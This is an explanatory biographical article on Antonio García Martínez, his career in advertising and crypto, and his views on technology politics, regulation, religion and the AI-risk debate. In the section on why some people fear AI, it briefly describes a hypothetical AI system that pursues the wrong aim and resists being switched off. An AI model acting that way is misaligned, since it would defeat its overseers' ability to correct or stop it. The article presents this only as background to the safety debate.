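# Antonio García Martínez on AI, technology politics and regulation

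## His career and the dispute over AI that he comments on

Antonio García Martínez is a technology entrepreneur and writer, best known for *Chaos Monkeys*, his 2016 memoir of Silicon Valley and a New York Times bestseller. He worked on Facebook's advertising system in the years around its initial public offering, later wrote a newsletter called The Pull Request, and co-hosts the podcast Moment of Zen. In February 2025 he became head of advertising at Base, a blockchain platform owned by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He has not worked at an AI laboratory, and he comments on AI after a career in advertising data and years of arguing about whether the technology industry does more harm than good.

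### From physics to Facebook

García Martínez left a doctorate in physics at Berkeley for Wall Street. From September 2005 to March 2008 he was a pricing quant at Goldman Sachs, building mathematical models to value what the bank traded. As the financial crisis developed, he returned to California and joined Adchemy, an advertising company. He left in 2010 to found AdGrok, which helped businesses automate their bids for advertisements on Google. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, accepted the company, and Twitter bought it in 2011. García Martínez joined Facebook instead of going to Twitter.

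His main work there was an advertising exchange, and the later dispute over Facebook was partly about systems like it. Suppose someone looks at a pair of shoes on a shop's website and leaves without buying them. The shop's advertising firm keeps a record of that browser. When the person opens Facebook, the exchange auctions the empty advertising space while the page loads. The firm recognises the browser and bids high to show the shoes again. Advertisers call this retargeting. Facebook had not previously used outside data to target its advertisements.

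In a 2023 interview with Aleph, an Israeli venture capital firm, García Martínez recalled pitching the idea to Mark Zuckerberg with several colleagues and getting three engineers to build it. He was a mid-level manager, somewhere around employee number 2,000, but advertising companies sent their entire senior staff to explain their plans to him. He compared Facebook to what physicists call a heat bath, a body so large that nothing attached to it can change its temperature. Start-ups had to react to Facebook, and a small change in its direction affected everyone else.

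He left in April 2013, worked for two more advertising and measurement firms, Nanigans and Branch, and advised Twitter. *Chaos Monkeys* draws on those years to give an insider's account of how start-ups and online advertising work. When politicians and journalists began attacking Facebook after the 2016 election, he had already built part of what they were criticizing. He therefore had knowledge that most of the critics lacked, as well as a reason to take the criticism personally.

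### Apple and the Lincoln Network

Apple hired him in April 2021 for its advertising platforms team. The hire became public on 10 May, and within two days Apple employees were circulating a petition about passages on women in *Chaos Monkeys* that they considered misogynistic, including one that called women in the San Francisco Bay Area "soft and weak" and "cosseted and naive". On 12 May Apple confirmed that he no longer worked there and said it had "always strived to create an inclusive, welcoming workplace". García Martínez replied that the petition quoted him out of context, that Apple's executives knew about the book, and that the company had asked his referees about his character. Some people in the industry thought Apple had punished him unfairly for personal writing. He later gave a different defence, telling Aleph that his editor had pushed for a saltier book than he wanted and that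 the narrator is only partly him.

The dismissal made him a full-time commentator. In *Merging to master*, the post that relaunched his newsletter, The Pull Request, he wrote that he had been quite content to become a dutiful Apple employee and that most of his friends had advised against it. The founders of Substack, which hosts the newsletter, then suggested that he write it full time. He took an advance from them, which he compared to a start-up's first investment, a debt he would have to scramble to repay.

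On 10 November 2021, Lincoln Network (2021), a Washington technology policy group now called the Foundation for American Innovation, announced that it was hiring García Martínez as a senior fellow on its policy team. He would cover technology, media and free expression online, keep publishing The Pull Request, write articles on technology policy and work on a second book. The group's executive director, Garrett Johnson, described its mission as bridging the cultures of Silicon Valley and Washington. It is not clear when the fellowship ended. AI was not among his announced subjects, and the fellowship is not evidence that he shares the positions on AI that the group took under its later name.

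### Spindl and Base

By then he was moving towards cryptocurrency. His next company, Spindl, worked on attribution, which means working out which advertisement, post or referral led a customer to act, so that the right party gets the credit and the money. Its market was "web3", the name promoters give to online services that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers. An ordinary online shop can add up its sales. Blockchain transactions are public, but as Spindl explained when it announced its first funding, somebody still has to work out which function of which program, called from which address, corresponds to a purchase or a move in a game.

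Spindl was founded before 2023, the year some biographical notes give. Axios (2022) reported its $7 million funding round in October 2022, and The Block's *Coinbase acquires web3 adtech platform Spindl* (2025) put the founding in 2022. When Spindl announced its sale on 31 January 2025, it said it had been at work for two and a half years, which points to the middle of 2022.

García Martínez's most recent post in his newsletter, *The Pull Request*, is dated 5 August 2022, a few months before AI became a subject of general public argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. His views on that argument are therefore found mainly in interviews, podcasts and short public comments.

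Coinbase bought Spindl for an undisclosed sum and made it part of Base, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain. García Martínez became Base's Director of Ads, and in July 2025 Spindl announced the launch of its advertisements in the Base app. That September he joined Meta's marketing chief on a16z's *Meta CMO* (2025), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Part of the conversation was about using AI to advertise to an "audience of one", the use of AI that most directly affects his own work.

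García Martínez's last known post is Director of Ads, but a change in Base's leadership makes his present position a little less certain. *Coinbase's Jesse Pollak hands Base app leadership to Cobie* (The Block, July 2026) reported that Pollak, who created Base and whose talks with Spindl had led to the sale, was giving up the app team. Pollak would concentrate on the underlying network, with trading, stablecoin payments and AI agents as priorities. It is unclear whether the change affected García Martínez.

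### Why some people fear AI

Some people expect AI to cause a catastrophe because of how engineers make it. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting it towards outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that plans better than people do could pursue the wrong aim very competently. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can achieve almost nothing once it is off. The error might be hard to detect beforehand and impossible to correct afterwards. Other people worry more about what humans could do with AI, such as designing weapons.

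AI safety is the field that studies these dangers, and alignment is the part that tries to make systems pursue what people actually want. A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is usually hostile, and people often apply it to those who only think the risk deserves attention.

For a long time this was a niche concern. Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024) traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which turned to these risks in 2005. The rationalists, an internet community devoted to reasoning clearly and correcting bias, grew around Yudkowsky's writing. According to Asparouhova, rich entrepreneurs approved of all this much as a financier approves of the arts.

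ChatGPT ended that comfortable arrangement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May a statement from the Center for AI Safety warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". Its signatories included leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who were building the technology themselves.

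The New Atlantis offers several unflattering explanations for this. The large laboratories may have wanted regulatory capture, in which rules serve the established companies they are meant to restrain. Engineers may be prone to treating social problems as formal puzzles. Or people in an industry whose venture funding had just crashed may have been reassured that it was important enough to regulate. Each explanation may be partly true, but they concern motives, and a person can have a poor motive for saying something true. They also fit the early history badly, because Yudkowsky's institute was already worried about AI in 2005, when there was no large AI business for regulation to protect.

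### What effective altruism has to do with it

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its followers compare causes by how much good a given effort achieves, which can lead them to rank preventing extinction very high. The world has about eight billion people, so an action that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in a million would save eight thousand lives on average. The figure becomes enormous if future generations count too.

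Reasoning like this led the movement to fund much AI safety work, and it brought many people into the field. The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. A critic can object that multiplying a guess by a vast population will make almost any precaution look worthwhile. Defenders answer that refusing to estimate a risk amounts to treating it as zero. But the fear does not depend on this arithmetic, since someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in ten would want to prevent it even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

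### The accelerationist answer

Accelerationism here means the view that technology should develop faster and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. García Martínez has called himself an accelerationist. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that applies this view specifically to AI and was named in mockery of effective altruism. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, in an announcement he later admitted was a bit of a joke. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company. Those who took up e/acc included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator.

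Its followers hold that people learn what a technology does by building and using it, and that an industry governed by fear will produce nothing of value. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Jezos and another founder, Bayeslord, objected to letting fear guide the industry, but The New Atlantis reports that they repeatedly said they supported work on alignment, which Bayeslord preferred to call "reliability engineering".

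The two sides agree on more than their insults suggest. They mainly disagree about whether mistakes with AI will be survivable. When mistakes are survivable, learning by doing works very well, and engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. Doomers claim that a sufficiently capable AI might leave no one able to study what went wrong. Accelerationists can reply that delay also harms people, including those who die of diseases that faster science would have cured, and that nobody knows how to design safeguards for machines that don't exist yet. Past technologies can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles them.

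Jezos said on Moment of Zen, the podcast García Martínez co-hosts, that e/acc was also meant to help builders feel happy about their place in society. Elsewhere he complained that engineers at big technology companies had learned to hate themselves, and said he had wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes. Much of e/acc is therefore a defence of engineers against their critics, and people can share that sentiment without having a worked-out opinion on whether advanced AI will be controllable.

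The dispute becomes practical when companies decide whether to release their models. A trained model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. "Open weights" means publishing those numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that keeps the weights private can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty model, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. This worries people who fear misuse, while supporters of release fear that a few companies will control the technology.

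Programmers resisted restrictions on software before the dispute over AI. According to The New Atlantis, open-source developers of the late 1990s refused to restrict how others used their code, and technologists objected when the United States controlled the export of cryptographic code as a munition. These precedents help explain why feelings about AI regulation are strong, but they don't settle the dispute, because a program that encrypts messages does not plan or act. By 2024 the dispute had reached legislators, most visibly over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

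### The tech right

The tech right consists of technology founders, investors and writers who moved towards the political right, largely in reaction to progressive politics, hostile press coverage and regulation. It grew out of the same period of recrimination as e/acc. The New Atlantis recounts that people in technology split into camps after 2016. Some felt remorse and campaigned against the harms of social media. Others blamed a progressive managerial class, read the anti-democratic bloggers Nick Land and Mencius Moldbug, and contributed to what became the New Right. The investor Peter Thiel, who had ties to that circle, backed J. D. Vance and Blake Masters in the 2022 elections. A third camp wanted more scientific and economic progress, and a fourth set out to reform San Francisco's government.

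García Martínez's career parallels the tech right's in several ways. He lost a job after a petition by colleagues, joined a technology policy group, and was involved with the University of Austin, whose founders include the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale and the journalist Bari Weiss. The tech right overlaps with e/acc but is a different group. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc's followers divided about evenly between left and right. This is weak evidence, but it counts against treating the movement as a branch of conservatism. Membership in the tech right also does not reliably show how dangerous someone thinks AI is, since Musk, who became its most prominent member, had signed the letter asking for a pause.

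## What he has written about technology, regulation and belief

García Martínez published twelve posts in his newsletter between January and August 2022, and none has AI in its title. There is no known essay by him on AI safety or effective altruism. His writing on technology therefore shows the attitudes he brought to the argument about AI, but not his position in it.

### The metaphor of *Chaos Monkeys*

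The title of his 2016 memoir refers to Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix engineers wrote to switch off the company's own servers at random while customers were watching. This tested whether the system could survive the loss of a machine, and it exposed weaknesses while engineers were at their desks and could repair them. It also encouraged engineers to build systems that didn't depend on any one server.

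In *Chaos Monkeys*, García Martínez likened Silicon Valley to a program that shuts down parts of a computer system at random to test whether the rest keeps working. A start-up displaces an established way of doing things, such as hailing a taxi, and people find out whether they needed it. The comparison is not entirely flattering, since the program acts without a plan, and the book's subtitle, *Obscene Fortune and Random Failure in Silicon Valley*, suggests that luck has a good deal to do with who gets rich.

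But the comparison makes disruption look like a public service, and in that respect it fails. Netflix owns the servers it breaks and can restart them within minutes. A taxi driver who borrowed money to buy a licence never agreed to the disruption and may not recover from it. Accelerationists and doomers disagree about much the same point in AI, but the book predates their dispute and is mostly about start-ups and advertising.

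He meant the book partly as a record. He told Aleph that he belongs to a generation that remembers life before the internet, and guessed that in a hundred years people would still read perhaps half a dozen books about the change. He wanted to have written one of them. In the headline of its review, CNN complained that he had compared Facebook's culture to fascism and failed to prove it, but García Martínez came to think the book was, if anything, pro-Facebook. He hung reproductions of the company's old posters, with slogans such as "Move fast and break things", in Spindl's office. He said Facebook's employees really did live by those slogans, although they followed no moral standard from outside the company. He did not think this made them unethical, but the observation is close to his complaint about secular society as a whole.

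### Facebook's advertising and Google's fine

In 2017 he wrote two columns for the Guardian, one against a technology company and one against a regulator. The first, on 2 May, was headlined "I'm an ex-Facebook exec: don't believe what they tell you about ads". That week, Truthdig's *Former Facebook Exec Claims the Tech Giant Can Influence Minds, Moods—and Elections* treated his claims as a revelation about the company's power. It also said Facebook handed over its users' browsing histories and shop purchases for targeting. In García Martínez's own account of his work, the data moved the other way, from outside into Facebook. The direction determines who holds the data afterwards, though people who dislike being tracked online may not care about it.

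The second column, on 1 July, appeared under the headline "By fining Google, Brussels bureaucrats show themselves to be absurd". Editors usually write headlines, but this one leaves little doubt that he opposed the fine. The European Commission had just fined Google €2.42 billion over comparison shopping services, which list what different shops charge for the same product. Google ran one, and its competitors relied on Google's search engine for visitors. The blogger Mish, who called the Commission's officials "nannycrats", set out its two findings in *Any Edge is Unfair!*. The Commission found that Google displayed its own service at or near the top of the results, and that it ranked rival services with general search algorithms whose criteria pushed them down. It concluded that Google had used its dominance in search to give its comparison service an illegal advantage.

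After a second fine, of €4.34 billion, the economist Pascal Salin (2018) argued against the regulator. He said that Google leads the market because it has outperformed its competitors, not because of abuse or help from the state, and that officials who punish it for its size misunderstand free and fair competition. García Martínez may have had other grounds.

The Commission objected to what Google did once it was big, so the argument doesn't answer its case, though it would be a good answer to the charge that Google was too big. A company can win one market fairly and then use it unfairly to win the next. A better argument against the fine is that shoppers can skip Google and go straight to Amazon. But the EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. Those judgments settle what European law forbids, but not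 whether the law is sensible.

### Caution and its costs

García Martínez made a broader complaint in The Pull Request's *The man whose software ate the world*, a friendly 2021 interview with Marc Andreessen. The two had co-hosted a show for a few months on Clubhouse, a live audio app. The interview was about Andreessen's essay "It's Time to Build", which he wrote after New York City appealed for rain ponchos to use as surgical gowns.

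García Martínez began with a scene from Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*. A train reaches a bridge too weak to carry it, the American passengers decide to cross at full speed, and the bridge collapses just behind them. He called this sort of thing crazy but admirable, though the passengers look admirable because Verne let them survive. He asked why such behavior now seemed more typical of China than of the United States.

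His own explanation was partly inefficiency, cronyism and regulatory capture. The rest was the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid anything that might do serious harm until they have evidence that it is safe. He said it "has taken over our entire lives". His main example was the COVID vaccine. He thought people could have had it in March 2020 and stopped the pandemic at the start, and he contrasted the delay with Jonas Salk's trial of his polio vaccine on a million children, including his own. He also complained that Germany had paused the AstraZeneca vaccine over a few reports of blood clots. Andreessen agreed and added that too many people now have the power to say no.

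Waiting does harm people when a disease is already spreading, and regulators can easily forget them. But the history of vaccines supports him less than he supposed. Moderna first injected a volunteer in March 2020 as part of a trial, when nobody knew whether the vaccine prevented disease. Salk's million children were also in a trial. Soon after the polio vaccine went into general use in 1955, faulty batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, infected people with live virus and paralysed about 200 of them.

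García Martínez was also less certain than his remark about the precautionary principle suggests. He told Andreessen that everyone tries to slow change down when it looks more threatening than promising, and that he did not know whether the cause was a lack of imagination "or perhaps even a correct risk-adjusted calculation". If slowing down is sometimes correct, nobody can defend speed in general, and people have to judge each technology by what it might do.

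In the interview he also touched on his planned second book, about spoken and written culture. He thought the biggest change of the past three centuries was that information had begun to travel separately from physical things, first by telegraph and now by internet. But Clubhouse, it seemed to him, brought back some features of life before print. Nobody recorded the conversations, so they survived only in listeners' memories, and people in distant time zones wrote to tell him they had missed the show.

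### Employees, managers and free speech

In disputes within technology companies, he sided with founders and owners against activist staff. In *Joe and I*, García Martínez (2022) defended the podcaster Joe Rogan against Spotify employees who wanted the company to drop him. He called the employees useless and narcissistic, hoped Spotify would dismiss them, and praised the managers of Coinbase, his future employer, for their "moral fortitude" in getting rid of malcontents.

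He turned this preference into a theory after Elon Musk took over Twitter. In a post of 18 November 2022, listed on upcarta's *Antonio García Martínez* page, he described Musk's conduct as "a revolt by entrepreneurial capital against the professional-managerial class regime". By that class he meant the salaried people who run institutions without owning them, and he included the media. He thought their dominance was greatest in large technology companies. This is the tech right's usual account of what went wrong in the industry.

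His position on online speech was consistent with this. In April 2022 he published "Freeze peach and the Internet" ("freeze peach" is a joking respelling of "free speech"). The Newcomer podcast episode *This Monolithic Other That Is Acting in Some Dark Confederacy*, on which he was the guest, introduced him as a defender of the free-speech side who was willing to argue with sceptical journalists.

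### Religion in secular politics

García Martínez grew up Catholic and converted to Judaism. He gave his reasons in *Why Judaism?*, an essay published in The Pull Request on 1 October 2021, and most of them are objections to secular society. He argued that every society needs a metaphysics, meaning some shared account of what is good that lets people discuss morals and politics, and that science cannot supply one. Scientists can estimate how many deaths closing the schools will prevent, but in his view that doesn't settle whether to sacrifice the old for the education of the young. Because secular people trust only empirical reasoning, he argued, they fight over such questions by citing weak studies, and their grasp of the facts suffers as well. He described liberals' preferred substitute, utilitarianism, as "ethics by Excel spreadsheet", though he allowed that it could clarify a trade-off.

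He thought that secular people, having no metaphysics of their own, fall back on old habits. In his view, Zionism was the only political faction in the West with a vision of the future. The others each wanted to return to a favourite year, such as 1984 for admirers of Reagan or 2009 for admirers of Obama. That left the two usual responses of a Christian society in a panic, which are brooding about a coming apocalypse and fervour for some utopian project. His examples were climate change and "wokeness", a vague and usually hostile word for progressive politics about race, sex and identity. He recommended Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a history of apocalyptic movements in Christian Europe, and took some consolation in modern outbursts being less bloody.

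About a week later, in a second essay for The Pull Request, he compared secular society to the Second Temple in Jerusalem. Jews prayed towards its innermost sanctuary, which was empty because the Ark of the Covenant had disappeared centuries earlier. He wrote that modern society also has an empty room at its centre, but hardly anyone can bear to leave it empty, so people fill it with capitalism, consumerism, social justice or themselves.

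In 2023 he summed up this view to Aleph as "Religion is conserved". The phrase echoes the conservation of energy in physics, and he meant that religion never disappears but can take new and worse forms. As evidence, he said that campaigners against slavery, and later for women's rights and civil rights, had often organised through churches. He credited the idea to writers such as Andrew Sullivan and Noah Smith. He also mentioned "The Moses Option", another essay on his conversion, written for the Jewish magazine Tablet. His editor there was shocked that the rabbis had asked him to make the State of Israel part of his life.

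The historian Tom Holland also influenced him. In The Pull Request's *Christ and his endless resurrections*, Holland told him that people in the West are like goldfish swimming in Christian water. Romans thought it mad to worship a man who had died a slave's death. Holland argued that modern progressives, including those who consider themselves opponents of Christianity, inherited their concern for victims from it. García Martínez found no equivalent of the victim as hero in Judaism, and he thought Christian reverence for victims could go badly wrong.

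The role of churches in abolition is good evidence for Holland's claim about inheritance, but poor evidence that people who lose one religion will always find another. To show that, García Martínez would need to compare societies that have become secular and see whether substitutes appeared in each, which he did not attempt. His definition of religion is also too broad to test the claim. He took from William James the idea that religion is belief in an unseen moral order to which society should conform, and he observed that nobody can see human rights through a microscope. By that standard anyone with moral convictions is religious, so the claim that religion always persists is true by definition.

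As a convert, he hardly regards "religious" as an insult. He objects to beliefs that people hold religiously without noticing, and without an old tradition to discipline them. He may be right that some environmentalists hold beliefs this way, but that has no bearing on how fast the planet is warming, which scientists can measure.

In The Week's *A viral conversion story and the paradox of choosing to leave modernity*, Damon Linker replied that García Martínez's case for conversion was "exceedingly modern" because it rested more on hostility to secular life than on Jewish scripture or tradition. García Martínez had partly admitted this in a footnote, where he noticed that his essay was turning into "Why not secular liberalism?" He had also offered a partial answer, arguing that religious faith, like marriage and military service, begins with a choice but brings duties that a person cannot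 later unchoose. A reader commenting on the essay objected that liberalism is only a minimal set of rules that lets people with different beliefs get along. On that view, it was never supposed to tell anyone what life is for.

García Martínez did not apply any of this to AI in the two newsletter essays or when he restated the idea to Aleph. He did not describe people who fear AI, or effective altruists, as followers of a substitute religion. The second essay does discuss minds far beyond human ones. He wrote that a nematode worm cannot understand the people who experiment on it, and that the gap between humans and whatever god-like thing might lie behind the universe, possibly an advanced alien species, is surely wider. But he was asking whether anyone could prove or disprove God's existence, and he concluded that a species that had only recently discovered antibiotics should be more modest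 about what it knows.

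## What he has said in interviews and podcasts

García Martínez described himself as an accelerationist on Aleph's podcast Invested. The host, Michael Eisenberg, recorded the interview in Israel in the summer of 2023 and delayed its release after the attacks of 7 October. AI comes up only a few times in more than an hour of conversation, and Eisenberg never asked whether it might be dangerous. Most of what García Martínez said about acceleration concerned journalists, San Francisco and Washington.

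### The backlash against technology

He recalled that technology journalists used to be an appreciative audience who went to the same parties as the people they wrote about. He said this ended when Donald Trump won the election in November 2016 (he twice said 2015, evidently a slip) and Facebook got the credit. He remembered a study, perhaps by the news site Recode, in which the tone of technology coverage turned negative that month. He thought journalists had mostly manufactured the backlash and politicians had less to do with it, though he conceded that manufactured stories can become real.

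His example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign. It had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a quiz app that also collected information about the friends of the people who took it. García Martínez called the story "trumped up". There is little evidence that the firm's personality profiles swung the election, so he has a good case on that point, but the leak was real. Facebook itself gave the figure of 87 million, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. When Eisenberg insisted that Cambridge Analytica had changed American politics, García Martínez replied that it had done so "by perception alone", although he readily agreed that political advertising on Facebook had changed American politics.

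A sudden change in the tone of coverage suggests that the election prompted it, but not that the new coverage was wrong. Reporters who went to their subjects' parties may have been too kind before.

He thought the hostility had pushed people in the industry in two directions. Ordinary employees became a little embarrassed and stopped talking about their Google jobs at Thanksgiving. Others, including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, became more attached to technology, and he counted himself among them: "some of us just retrench into more pro-techness and more accelerationism". He credited this idea to an article by Nadia Asparouhova in Tablet. By then he had stopped talking to conventional journalists and had no idea what the New York Times was publishing about technology.

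He also said he was "not 100% pro-tech" and that he had put his reservations in *Chaos Monkeys*. He raised one of these reservations in the interview when he partly blamed the industry for the state of San Francisco. He said that banks and hedge funds put their names on New York's museums and hospitals, while technology companies have little connection to their city and many of their people leave once they have made their money.

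The word "retrench" is revealing because it describes a response to critics. Someone who believes the press treated Facebook unfairly may well distrust later warnings about technology. But some of the warnings about AI came from the people building it, so the dispute over Facebook is a poor guide to whether those warnings are right.

### A gas pedal and a brake

Eisenberg asked how a city with such progressive politics, and in his view such bad government, could produce driverless cars and AI start-ups. García Martínez answered that progressivism is like a car's gas pedal and conservatism like its brake, and that a car with only one of them "just spins out of control".

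He used "progressivism" mainly to mean permissiveness. He said the counterculture of the 1960s came to San Francisco and never left, and that it made the city far too relaxed about fentanyl and methamphetamine but also made people willing to try strange things. He mentioned Stewart Brand, who influenced Steve Jobs and whose *Whole Earth Catalog* encouraged readers to live off the grid and build their own equipment. García Martínez had thought Uber's first pitch was a bad idea, and he couldn't see who would let a stranger from Airbnb into their house. He doubted that any other city would have entertained such ideas. He called San Francisco America's petri dish, which might grow either destructive urban policies or autonomous vehicles. He summed up the city with the image of a driverless car weaving around a homeless person, which he called a dystopia.

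The comparison is more favorable to progressives than the tech right usually is, because it presents them as the people who let new things happen. It also fits badly with accelerationism, because accelerationists want only to go faster and have no use for a brake. He might answer that he meant brakes were missing on drugs and crime, not on inventions.

Cruise, a driverless car company he had praised and whose app he had on his phone, soon provided a test. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended the company's permits that month. Its competitor Waymo kept its cars on the road and later expanded, so regulators had stopped one company without stopping the technology. But doomers doubt that the worst failures of advanced AI would be survivable, as this one was.

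### AI in writing and advertising

When Eisenberg asked whether writing would matter as much in an age of AI, García Martínez said it would matter more. He argued that AI "removes the middling and the mediocre" and that the best human work becomes more valuable once machines produce the average work. His example was Substack writers with 20,000 subscribers paying five dollars a month. That comes to $100,000 a month before fees, so he was describing a very small group.

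The economic argument is plausible but incomplete. Few readers will pay for an adequate article if a machine can write one for almost nothing. Readers may spend the money they save on a writer they admire, but some will keep it. The prediction also assumes that AI stays worse than the best writers, and as models improve, more human work will count as middling.

A further difficulty is that if AI takes over writing that is merely adequate, it also takes the jobs in which people learn to write better, and there may eventually be fewer excellent writers to benefit from the change. His first pay in the United States came from such a job, an internship on the city desk of a Miami newspaper. He told Eisenberg that most people can probably train themselves to write adequately but that writing well is hard. He did say that only a subset of writers would do very well.

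He discussed AI in advertising in an October 2023 interview on Lightspeed, *How Onchain Attribution Will Catalyze Crypto's Growth*, which was otherwise about measuring advertisements on blockchains. He discussed it again in the September 2025 a16z conversation about an "audience of one". His Facebook exchange only chose among existing advertisements, whereas generative AI can also make them. Companies were already selling AI-generated advertisements in early 2023. Omneky, which sponsored the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, offered to generate hundreds of thousands of variations and personalize them.

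### Technology against Washington

Towards the end of the interview, Eisenberg described a clash between technology and Washington over issues including AI and crypto. García Martínez talked about crypto and the industry as a whole, but not AI. He thought the clash was inevitable because technology is "inherently destabilizing". The industry was also a large target, since it included most of the world's biggest companies.

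He also thought the technology industry defended itself badly. He had seen some of this through his think tank work, and he repeated a running joke in Washington that the industry's lobbyists are terrible. He said Google and Facebook had brilliant people and enormous budgets, yet got less out of Congress than an obscure healthcare company in Pennsylvania with a friend in the House.

Eisenberg asked whether the fighting would continue. García Martínez expected it to get worse but was not troubled, saying "we just need to accelerate". He said that if companies moved faster, officials would be slow to react. Eisenberg interrupted to ask whether that would harm democracy, and García Martínez replied that it would improve democracy, if anything, but did not explain how.

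One could use Uber to support his argument. It attracted passengers in many cities before officials had written rules for it, so passengers could judge the service from experience rather than imagination. But by the time officials caught up, Uber had customers and drivers who would fight a ban, so the company had partly made the decision for the officials. This problem is worse when a product does serious harm before anyone notices.

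A few minutes later he complained about something similar in Israel. The day before, he had been at a demonstration in Jerusalem against the government's plan to weaken the Supreme Court. He found it odd that people calling themselves pro-democracy wanted judges who could overrule an elected parliament. A company that deliberately moves faster than a legislature can act also leaves elected representatives with less power, and voters never chose the company either.

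When Eisenberg asked García Martínez whether he would move to an undemocratic country to speed up technology, he said he "would not make the China trade". He also would not give up the freedom to stand in a public square and say what he liked, which he considered a human right distinct from democracy. He was talking about where he would live and said nothing about competing with China in AI.

### The AI debate on Moment of Zen

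Moment of Zen began in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. García Martínez's co-hosts were Erik Torenberg, who ran the podcast network Turpentine, and Dan Romero, a former Coinbase executive who was building Farcaster, a social network on a blockchain. García Martínez had a small investment in Farcaster.

Moment of Zen turned to AI in its sixth episode, *The AI moment, AI vs crypto*, in January 2023. The guests were Amjad Masad of the programming-tools company Replit, Flo Crivello of the software company Teamflow, and Nathan Labenz, who was about to launch The Cognitive Revolution. The episode notes list a four-minute segment called "Antonio's AI skepticism". About twenty minutes later, García Martínez and Crivello, who was sceptical of crypto, began arguing so heatedly that Romero tried to calm everybody down. García Martínez was running a crypto company, and the crypto exchange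 FTX had collapsed two months earlier, just as AI began to attract the excitement that crypto had lost. He therefore had a commercial reason to doubt the enthusiasm for AI, though that doesn't mean he was wrong.

A shorter cut came out a month later as The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Moment* (2023). Its notes instead list a segment called "Antonio's skepticism about transhumanism". Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to escape biological limits, for example by living far longer or merging their minds with machines. In both versions, a segment on AI's "jump in generality" follows within five minutes, so the two titles probably describe the same exchange. If so, his scepticism was narrower than the first title suggests, and was more about what people might become than whether AI would improve. But in the longer version, the segment comes directly after a prediction,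 which the notes don't attribute to anyone, that "all knowledge work will be automated in 20 years". He may have been disputing that as well.

They also don't give his reasons. He may doubt that transhumanists will get what they want, or that they should want it. His religious essays make the moral objection easy to imagine, but he may have meant only that they are unlikely to succeed. He could hold either view and still want ordinary technology to develop faster.

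The shorter version also includes about three minutes of his scepticism about bounties, which are payments offered to anyone who completes a given task, such as building a piece of software. AI makes bounties more attractive because a programmer with good tools can finish many such tasks alone, and the episode's description mentions a "1000x developer". The notes again omit his reasons. His scepticism more likely comes from his view of how teams work than from an objection to paying strangers for results, since Spindl's product rewarded whoever had brought in a customer. He told Aleph that he did not believe in fully remote work, and Spindl kept a house with bedrooms so that distant employees could come and work together.

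### The debates about AI safety

Moment of Zen also broadcast long arguments about whether AI is dangerous, and García Martínez seems to have missed most of them. According to the show's notes, he was away for the April 2023 debate on the open letter calling for a pause. In *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, the e/acc founders Beff Jezos and Bayeslord talked with Torenberg, Romero and Labenz for more than two hours. They discussed whether society would "botch AI like we botched nuclear", by which accelerationists usually mean that fear of reactors left countries burning coal, which killed far more people. They also discussed whether humans are now where Neanderthals were before modern humans arrived. That comparison usually supports the case that AI is dangerous, because a species can lose its place to a more capable one even if nobody plans it. García Martínez was not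 among the speakers, so these arguments are not evidence of his own opinion.

The later episodes follow much the same pattern. The table combines episode descriptions from MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast "Moment of Zen"* and Moment of Zen's *Episodes*.

| Date | Subject | Speakers besides Torenberg | Includes García Martínez? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Forbes's naming of Beff Jezos | Jezos, Bayeslord, Labenz, Romero | Yes |
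| January 2024 | The meaning of e/acc | Asparouhova, Bayeslord | No |
| February 2024 | Crypto, with a part on AI and the internet economy | Chris Dixon of a16z, Romero | Yes |
| April 2024 | AI, religion and longevity | Bryan Johnson | Yes |
| April 2024 | e/acc against effective altruism | Haseeb Qureshi and the hosts of Bankless | No |
| August 2024 | AI policy under Trump or Harris | Samuel Hammond, Labenz | No |
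| August 2024 | AI as a threat like nuclear weapons | Joshua Steinman, Labenz | No |
| September 2024 | AI safety and national security | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Noah Smith | No |

His absence is only weak evidence that the subject bored him. The Amodei interview and the argument about effective altruism came from other podcasts, so he could not have joined them. He was also busy with a company. The show released 24 episodes between the end of March and early September 2024, and six of their descriptions mention him. Four of those six episodes were largely about crypto, and one was about the debate between Joe Biden and Trump. In August he joined an interview with Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, that covered crypto regulation in Washington, but he did not join that month's discussions of AI policy. Hammond, who spoke in one of those discussions, worked for the Foundation for American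 Innovation, García Martínez's former think tank.

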